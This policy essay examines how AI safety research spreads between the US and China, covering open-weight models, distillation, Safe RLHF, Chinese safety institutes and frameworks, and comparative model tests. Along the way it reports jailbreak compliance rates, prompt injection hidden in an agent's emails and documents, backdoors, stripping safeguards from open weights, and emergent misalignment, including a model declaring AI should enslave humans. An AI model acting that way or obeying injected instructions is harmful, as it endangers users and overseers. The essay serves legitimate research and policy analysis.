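The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional body that publishes many computing journals, had made a similar mistake in 2019, soon after Huawei went on the Entity List. On 29 May it confirmed that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers for its journals, though they could still submit their own and attend conferences. CCF suspended cooperation with the IEEE's communications society. The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, after the Commerce Department clarified that export rules didn't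 require it.

In both cases an organisation run by scientists read American law too broadly and retreated within a week under pressure from China. NeurIPS went further than the IEEE, since it would have rejected the papers themselves, and it had less excuse, because the IEEE's experience was well known. The damage also lasted longer. CAST did not withdraw its measures after the apology, and a Chinese scientist who had helped run reviewing at earlier conferences told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" at home.

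It is still unclear how many of them stayed away. The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, and there seems to be no public count yet of Chinese submissions or registrations. NeurIPS (2026) reported 477 workshop proposals, many more than the year before, but that figure covers every country.

Chinese researchers are still on the NeurIPS 2026 programme. Tie-Yan Liu, who runs a research academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk on 8 December. NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026) describes him as the first scholar from a mainland Chinese university or institute to give one at the main venue. Liu spent more than twenty years at Microsoft, where he was deputy head of the Beijing laboratory. Satinder Singh of Google DeepMind is due to speak the next morning about aligning AI agents with human values.

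Another conference gives a hint of what to expect. CCF had recently downgraded IJCAI, a large general AI conference, from its A category to B. Chinese researchers still sent more than 4,000 papers to the August 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60 percent of the total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. They were the largest group to register, with 669 people, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer in the halls. One of the organisers said German visa officers in Guangzhou had refused many applications. Visa refusals seem to have kept more Chinese researchers away from IJCAI than the downgrade did. But a downgrade is milder than a call for a boycott, so Chinese submissions to NeurIPS may have been affected more.

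### What companies keep to themselves

In 2022 OpenAI published a paper detailing the RLHF training of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors had written and rated answers, and the three training steps had used roughly 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. A year later, in its report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. When it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning that the model writes before it answers and hid the raw text, partly to keep competitors from copying it. As a result, safety researchers outside the company could not check whether the reasoning matched the answer.

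Google DeepMind has also become more guarded about publishing. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT. A person close to the company denied that it blocks research on security flaws.

ETO's ranking of companies by safety papers reflects some of this. Microsoft has 326, Tencent 162 and Alibaba 125. OpenAI and Anthropic both fall outside the top ten, below Baidu's 76. The ranking makes them look more secretive than they are, because both put much of their safety research on their own websites, which a database of academic papers can easily miss. OpenAI has also continued to publish methods in full. In December 2024, it described how it trains models to recall its written safety rules and reason about them before they answer. But Blockport's *US-China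 AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, notes that the developers of most frontier models do not report results on standard measures of safety.

The legal exemption for published research has less effect when companies keep their work secret, because it doesn't require them to publish. The research that crosses the border freely is mostly university work, along with the finished results that companies are willing to share. Unlike an export control, company secrecy applies equally to friends and rivals. A professor at Stanford usually knows no more about how OpenAI trained its latest model than a professor at Tsinghua.

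### Chinese models in Western laboratories

Open-weight models make up for part of this, and many of the best are now Chinese. WIRED found Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, in 63 of the 2025 NeurIPS papers with American authors. By January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). Authors at Chinese institutions, in turn, used Meta's Llama models in 106 papers and the transformer, the network design that Google researchers invented in 2017, in 292.

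Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by declaring that AI should enslave humans. The team could not see what had changed inside GPT-4o, because OpenAI lets customers train the model further on OpenAI's servers but does not give them its weights.

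In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice until it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, then looked for what had changed inside it. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. The team averaged the activations over harmful answers and over harmless ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v, along which the two kinds of answer differ. If v has length one and h is an activation, then h − (h·v)v is that activation with its component along v removed.

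When the team removed this direction while the model was running, most of the harmful answers stopped. Removing the same direction also worked on versions of Qwen trained on other kinds of bad advice, which suggests that different harmful training sets cause much the same internal change. Adding it to the original, well-behaved Qwen made that model give harmful answers. A developer might use this to spot a model going wrong during training, though a 14-billion-parameter model is small and the pattern may be less clear in larger ones.

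The experiment requires reading and changing a model's activations while it answers, which companies that sell access to closed models do not allow. OpenAI's researchers published a similar finding about GPT-4o in the same month, but only they had the access needed to make it. The London team could have used an American model instead of a Chinese one, because Meta and Google also release weights. Qwen is popular with researchers because it is capable, comes in many sizes and mostly has a permissive licence.

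When researchers rely heavily on one family of models, they risk mistaking its quirks for general findings. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a Qwen model gained about 21 points on a mathematics test when they rewarded its answers at random, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. A safety result checked only on Qwen could also be specific to Qwen.

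In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives proposed barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to the news site The Record. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users of these models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They also want the United States to build up its own open models. In June, *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had presented China's advanced AI as a threat to American national security.

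Concern about open-weight models has some basis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models in 2025. Under a common jailbreak, even the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. A developer could also plant a backdoor, which users would struggle to find even with access to the weights.

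The proposal is not law, and its effect on safety research would depend on its wording. Universities get most of their federal research money as grants, so a ban limited to contracts would let most academics keep working with Qwen. But a firm that tests AI systems for the Pentagon works under contract, so without an exemption it might have to stop studying the models that worry the two chairs.

### Distillation

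Knowledge from American closed models also reaches China through the models' answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

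When one model is trained on another's answers, whether it picks up safe behaviour along with abilities depends largely on the questions asked. Somebody who wants a better programming model asks for programs, and will collect very few refusals. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that safety-trained models became less safe when they learned to reason through this kind of distillation. R1 was not a very safe teacher, so a more cautious American model might have done less harm in its place.

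Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that one model can pass a preference to another through seemingly unrelated data. They told a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, although the lists never mentioned owls. This failed when the two models came from different families. A Chinese company that trains its own model on Claude's answers about mathematics is therefore unlikely to pick up Claude's caution by accident. To get that, it would have to ask Claude dangerous questions and train its model on the refusals.

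## Is safety knowledge used once it arrives?

Chinese researchers have studied, reproduced and improved Western safety methods. Chinese companies have been slower to apply these methods to the models they release. Tests in mid-2026 still found a gap between Chinese and American models, though at least one Chinese company had narrowed it.

### Four stages of use

A safety method that crosses a border can go through four stages. Somebody reads it, reproduces it, improves it, and applies it to a model that the public can use.

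A citation suggests that a researcher has read a paper, though people also cite papers they have barely opened. Someone who has reproduced a method can show working code and results close to the original ones. An improved method should beat the old one in a fair comparison, and the claim of improvement is more convincing if unconnected researchers then adopt the new method. Application is the hardest stage to confirm because companies seldom publish their full training methods, and the best evidence is a technical report on a released model. Tests can show whether the model behaves safely, but they may not reveal which method was used, since a model could have learned to refuse malware requests in several ways.

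### From RLHF to Safe RLHF

RLHF came from Western laboratories, mainly OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and Chinese researchers have taken it through all four stages. The clearest improvement is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023), from Yaodong Yang's alignment group at Peking University. The group relied heavily on American work. They started from Alpaca, a small chatbot that Stanford researchers had made from Meta's LLaMA model, and took some of their first prompts from Anthropic's published red-teaming data. They also trained a version with ordinary RLHF for comparison, so they had reproduced the original method.

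In ordinary RLHF, people choose which of two answers they prefer, which can be confusing. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but a refusal is safer. The Peking team asked its raters to rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Raters agreed with one another 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on safety, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

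The team used these rankings to train two scoring models. The reward model, R, gives higher scores to more helpful answers. The cost model, C, gives harmful answers a positive score and harmless ones a negative score. Training then tries to

maximise E[R(x, y)] while keeping E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's answer, E is the average over many prompts and answers, and d is a safety margin. The goal is to make the chatbot as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score at or below −d.

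To enforce the limit, the team trained the chatbot to raise R − λC, where R is the helpfulness score, C is the harm score and λ is the penalty for harm. Suppose the detailed reply scores 3 for helpfulness and 2 for harm, while the refusal scores 0 and −1. If λ is 0.5, the detailed reply gets 2 points and the refusal 0.5, so training favours the detailed reply. If λ is 2, they get −1 and 2, so training favours the refusal. During training, the program raises λ when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when average harm is below. The team also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced the two goals as well.

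After three rounds of training, the share of the chatbot's answers that human raters marked as harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Its helpfulness rating, based on human comparisons, rose by 364 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that means people would prefer its answer to the original model's about 89 percent of the time.

The experiment was a fairly easy test, because Alpaca started with little safety training, the team wrote its own test prompts, and the method covered only single questions rather than conversations. The limit, d, also applies to the average score, so if d is zero, three harmless answers that score −1 each can offset a harmful one that scores 3.

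American researchers soon took up Beijing's improvement to a method that had begun in the West. Within five months, a team at Tulane University published *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which keeps the harm limit but replaces the reinforcement learning with a simpler training step. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty for breaking the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances help against harm while the model writes. It also describes another new method, RAD, which constrains the whole spread of harm scores instead of the average. In China, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extended the original method to models that handle images.

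It is less clear whether Safe RLHF has reached the fourth stage. The Peking group released the small models it had trained, but no major company seems to have said that it trained a commercial model this way. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek described using separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. R1 is therefore a released Chinese model trained using RLHF, with scores split much as in Safe RLHF, but DeepSeek did not describe a harm limit or a moving penalty.

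### China's answer to the safety institutes

Governments can borrow institutions as well as methods. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how Chinese experts then pushed for one of their own. In June 2024 several of them welcomed the idea on a panel in Beijing, after the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised it. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become China's institute.

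The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing organisations, so the government did not have to choose between them. Members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's.

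CnAISDA can represent China abroad, advise the government and bring experts together. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on testing and standards for AI in critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). But Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do, and it has no known power to make a company hand over a model. Some members run their own tests. Zeng Yi, one of the experts behind the association, directs a separate institute for the city of Beijing. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for extreme risks developed there.

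Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as evidence that safety ideas can spread without a treaty. That seems right, although the Chinese version kept the diplomatic role and left out the testing. Its diplomacy also faces obstacles. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China. One CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy, is on the US Entity List, and another, the industry ministry's CCID, does work for the arms industry, which could make American officials more wary.

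Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both countries, not only China, the people who know how to test models often lack authority, while those with authority lack specialists.

### Red lines and promises

The state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing extreme AI risks in July 2025 and a second version a year later. The framework sets red lines, which are outcomes that developers must not accept, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that they need stronger safeguards. A model is in the green, yellow or red zone depending on which lines it has crossed.

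OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their frameworks in a similar way.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2026) | OpenAI (2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk areas | Hacking, biological and chemical harm, mass persuasion, loss of control | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, AI that improves itself | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, AI that speeds up AI research, misalignment |
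| Thresholds | Yellow and red lines | "High" and "Critical" abilities | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alerts |
| Intended user | Any developer | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |

The last row matters most because critics can check whether a Western company kept its framework's promises about its own models, while the Shanghai framework offers advice. The World Internet Conference notes that the Shanghai framework also defines red lines by outcomes, whereas Western companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do.

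The Western frameworks do not set a high standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published, none of them Chinese, on 65 criteria and scored them between 8 and 35 percent. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute criticises the frameworks for "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so it has reason to be demanding.

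In November 2026 Concordia and the Beijing company Z.ai adapted the Shanghai framework for open-weight models. A developer can monitor users and withdraw a model only while it keeps the model on its own servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Under the framework, developers should test the model before release by removing its safeguards, as a well-funded attacker would, and measuring what it can then do. They should open access to a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and withhold the weights of a red-zone model. The framework gives no numbers for how much lower the thresholds should be, and leaves that to an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and how well society could cope.

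At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese company Z.ai, then called Zhipu, also joined Western companies in pledging to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds by February 2025. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that no Chinese signatory had kept the Seoul pledges by October 2025. Z.ai's joint framework came out 21 months after the deadline, and it reads more as guidance for the industry than as a commitment by Z.ai. DeepSeek joined China's domestic pledges in December 2024 but did not join a second round.

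### What the tests found

The best evidence on whether developers use safety knowledge comes from giving Chinese and American models the same tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak in 2025, also tested agents built on them. It reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. The American models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Since gpt-oss has open weights, as DeepSeek's models do, openness alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

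Z.ai did better in 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the model as an office assistant, with malicious instructions hidden in its emails, calendar and documents. None of the 31 publicly known attacks tried took control of it. When an automated system invented new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American ones.

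The testers also sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software in ten tasks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

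CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without any filters Z.ai might use on its own service. The results fairly compare what a member of the public can get, but they are a poor measure of how well each company trains its models. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can also remove its refusals altogether.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome because it describes part of its purpose as advancing American leadership in AI. But Chinese evaluators have found similar weaknesses. According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, a large state-affiliated think tank reported that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. A Chinese state-affiliated body has little reason to exaggerate this problem, so its findings lend some support to CAISI's.

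Concordia tests models from both countries and combines each model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards into a risk index. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that in the platform's first year of results, the risk from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while the risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then declined. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that by May 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not. Concordia's unflattering results for Chinese models are more believable because it writes frameworks with some of the developers whose models it tests, which gives it a reason to judge them gently.

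The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a similar conflict, since it also builds models. Its first round of tests, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven risk areas, including hacking, deception and models copying themselves. No model from any country crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The next edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 harder hacking scenarios. CAICT also tests models, but companies register to take part (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*), so a company that expects a bad result can stay away.

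Weak safeguards allow more harm as models become more capable. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent. CAISI found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. In October 2026, Concordia reported that Moonshot was curbing Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

Z.ai had already gone further on 14 August, when it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the most sensitive features. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia said he knew of no earlier case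 of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons.

Z.ai applied a safety practice to a major model when it restricted access to GLM-5.3, but only for the short time until it published the weights. Its partners had time to fix some of the flaws the model could find. Once the weights were public, users could retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

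### Borrowing, independent work and regulation

When a Chinese model behaves more like an American one, its developer may have borrowed a method, worked it out independently or followed a Chinese rule. It can be hard to tell which. For example, the Peking group scored helpfulness and safety separately in *BeaverTails*, a dataset paper from July 2023, and Meta's Llama 2 paper described separate reward models for the two in the same month. Neither team is likely to have copied the other so quickly. DeepSeek could later have taken the idea from either team or developed it independently.

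Borrowing is easier to show when writers name their sources. Tse and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the worst-case risks of open-weight models and British-backed research on filtering dangerous material out of training data. They also rely on a paper by researchers at Microsoft's Beijing lab and the University of Science and Technology of China, who found that an attacker can get a safety-trained model to write the examples needed to undo its safety training. Research from an American company's lab in China, done with a university now on the Entity List, therefore reached a Chinese developer's safety guidance.

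Chinese regulation gives companies a separate reason to control their models. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political content as well as for accidents and weapons. The 2023 rules on generative AI required safety assessments that mainly concerned politically sensitive material, according to Singer and colleagues. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must build one bank of questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first and no more than 5 percent of the second. A company could use RLHF to pass this test without considering biological weapons.

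This may help explain DeepSeek's results in 2025. Its models were easy to jailbreak, yet by CAISI's count they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. DeepSeek could evidently shape what its models said, and Chinese rules gave it more reason to do so on politics than on hacking. But CAISI chose which narratives to count, and a model can also pick up such views from Chinese text without deliberate training.

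Chinese rules have since moved closer to Western concerns. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's internet regulator guided a national AI safety framework, whose second version came out in 2025, and many of the country's leading technical experts helped write it. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in April 2026 ten government bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. Some foreign ideas therefore probably reach Chinese companies through Chinese regulators, and a company may follow the resulting rules without having read the original research.

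Z.ai's two-week delay probably had more than one cause. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was a well-known American precedent, and CAISI had published its criticism of GLM-5.2 five weeks before the announcement. Z.ai also had commercial reasons, since saying that a model is almost too good at hacking is effective advertising. Borrowing from the West probably played some part, though the public record doesn't show how much. Z.ai had signed the Seoul pledges and worked with Concordia, which follows Western safety research closely.

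## Can sharing safety research make a rival more dangerous?

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which showed that a Chinese company will sometimes act on safety concerns. People who favour restriction can welcome this and still not want to share safety research with a rival. A safety method may also make the rival's AI more capable or more useful to its army, and developers who feel safer may take bigger risks.

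### Side effects on ability

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper shows how much more useful RLHF can make a model. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The training taught the small model to do what people asked, which is most of what a customer pays for, but didn't give it more knowledge than the large one. A Chinese company that can't buy enough advanced chips has good reason to want a method like that.

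Alignment also serves the goals of whoever does it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that developers can use RLHF to teach a model Communist Party ideology as well as values that Americans support. Censors and safety teams both need models that reliably refuse certain questions.

Safety research can also improve a model's abilities in less obvious ways. A developer can turn a test of hacking ability into training material by rewarding the model when it passes. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, mainly to find evidence that it is safe to use, but RAND notes that their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which especially help developers with few chips.

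Testers can also pass on tricks that make a model perform better. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. A developer can build such tricks into the product.

Armies need reliability more than most customers do, because a commander can't trust a targeting system that misreads a photograph of a tank when someone has stuck tape on it. Reliability also helps surveillance, because a face-recognition system that resists hostile inputs is harder for a dissident to fool with make-up.

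Some of this reliability would benefit the other side too. A method that kept a Chinese early-warning system from mistaking a satellite launch for an attack would protect Americans. But the same method might also make Chinese drones better at finding American ships.

### Do safety scores just follow general ability?

If most safety research were ability research under another name, it would be hard to share one without the other. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested a related question, which is whether models that are better in general also do better on safety tests. (Safetywashing means presenting a gain in ability as progress on safety.)

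The team collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the 12 that best separated the chatbots. This sum, which served as each chatbot's capability score, accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results, so a chatbot that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

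They then ranked the chatbots by capability score and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated, and −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score meant a safer model.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
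|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It knows everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It refuses harmful requests under attack | −31.4% |
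| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids ruthless behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two tests of general ability was 67.5 percent, and the team counted anything below 40 percent as low. Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study correlated strongly with general ability. QuALITY is on the list because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

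A method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score may well make the model more accurate at everything, so sharing it would also make a rival's models more capable. Withholding it would not keep those models untruthful for long, because their scores would rise as they became more capable. But more capable models did somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks and flattery, so a rival can't count on getting these kinds of safety just by building a larger model. Sharing a method that improves them could add a lot to safety, and there is less reason to expect a large gain in ability.

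This is only an inference, because Ren and colleagues compared different models with one another. To measure a capability externality directly, a researcher would have to test one model's general ability before and after applying a safety method. A high correlation also doesn't show the direction of causation. Training a bigger model raises its ETHICS score, but work on machine ethics won't necessarily make models better at mathematics.

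The results also depend on how researchers measure safety. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. One standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20.1 percent with accuracy on a general-knowledge test. The Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 95.5 percent, because it also improves when a model gives more right answers. In the simplest case, a perfectly calibrated model that is right a share p of the time has an average Brier score of p(1 − p), and lower is better. A model that is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.24, and one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09, although both are equally well calibrated. An official who looked only at Brier scores might wrongly conclude that calibration research was too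 close to ability research to share.

The percentages are dated because they come from chatbots such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which did not reason at length before answering as current models do. The study also left out interpretability and backdoor detection, which lacked well-established tests, so it can't settle whether RAND is right to worry about interpretability.

### Four risks in four areas

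Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint safety research with a rival. The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm.

They apply these to four areas. Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave.

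| | Advancing the frontier | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Enabling sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely when it only confirms known facts, though some methods could reveal new properties of a model | Avoidable if both sides check only claims they already know about | A real concern, because inspectors could learn about chips and data-centre security | Possible, because a rival could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
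| Protocols | Unlikely, because they write down existing knowledge | Minimal where both sides already know the subject | Low if they avoid detailed national-security procedures | No direct access to AI systems, but a state could bend standards in its own favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because general research tools also speed up ordinary AI development | Possible, but partners can more easily notice a rival's progress on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems; unlikely for general testing software | A serious concern, because a rival could misuse computing power or plant a backdoor |
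| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though developers may compete to pass a hard test | Possible, because tricks for drawing out abilities also improve models, and scores can guide weapons work | High for tests of hacking, low for tests of bias | Low for shared question sets, higher if testers get access to each other's models |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to work on together, but they don't advise against the other two. They also suggest ways to lower some of the risks, such as developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws.

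The four areas do not include training methods such as RLHF, so the paper's judgement on verification doesn't show whether an American company should explain its alignment training to a Chinese one. The paper also bases its judgements on reasoning and examples, and doesn't measure how much a rival would gain.

A bigger limit, stated in the paper, is that it assesses risks and not benefits. Protocols look safe largely because they contain little that is new to either side, but for the same reason they may do little good. Joint tests for biological weapons could expose secrets and still be worthwhile if they prevented an epidemic.

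### Seatbelts and brakes

A safety method could encourage a rival to be reckless even if it added nothing to the rival's ability. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". If AI became easier to control, the Chinese government and Chinese companies would be more willing to use it in power grids, weapons and military planning, and China would become a stronger competitor. If the AI were only slightly safer, it might still start a military crisis or cause an accident that affected other countries.

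Economists use the term risk compensation for cases where added safety leads people to take more risks. Purely as an illustration, suppose that the risk from a country's AI equals its pace of development divided by its safety knowledge, and that all three start at 1. The country then receives research that doubles its safety knowledge. If it speeds up development by 40 percent, its risk falls to 1.4/2, or 0.7. If it speeds up by 120 percent, its risk rises to 2.2/2, or 1.1.

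In general, if knowledge grows by a fraction k and pace by a fraction p, the new risk is (1 + p)/(1 + k) times the old. Risk rises only if pace grows by a larger percentage than knowledge. If pace grows by a smaller percentage, risk still falls, but by less than it would have if pace had stayed the same.

This calculation leaves out the country that shared the research. Suppose it also started with a risk of 1, learned nothing new, and sped up by 40 percent because its rival had done so. Its own risk would rise to 1.4. With the recipient's risk at 0.7, the combined risk would be 2.1, slightly higher than the 2 before sharing, even though the recipient had become safer.

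No single number can measure pace or safety knowledge. The formula also assumes that the recipient applies what it learns, which Chinese companies have often been slow to do. It counts accidents but not the danger from a stronger Chinese army. Most importantly, it doesn't explain why a country would speed up by 40 percent rather than 120. Explaining that requires a model of the competition.

### What race models assume and find

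*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

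If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and each makes its best choice given what the others do, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

where n is the number of teams. (If μ is greater than en, the chance is zero.) Take μ = 1. Two teams with maximum enmity face a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five such teams face 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely, because neither any longer gains enough from winning to cut corners.

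This supports cooperation, and Armstrong and colleagues mention sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to reduce enmity. But they also find that if the two hostile teams learn how skilled they both are, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. An exchange of test results could therefore build trust but also show each side how close the race is. We can't use the model to judge whether new safety research leads to recklessness, because the teams choose how careful to be but never learn how to make the same AI safer.

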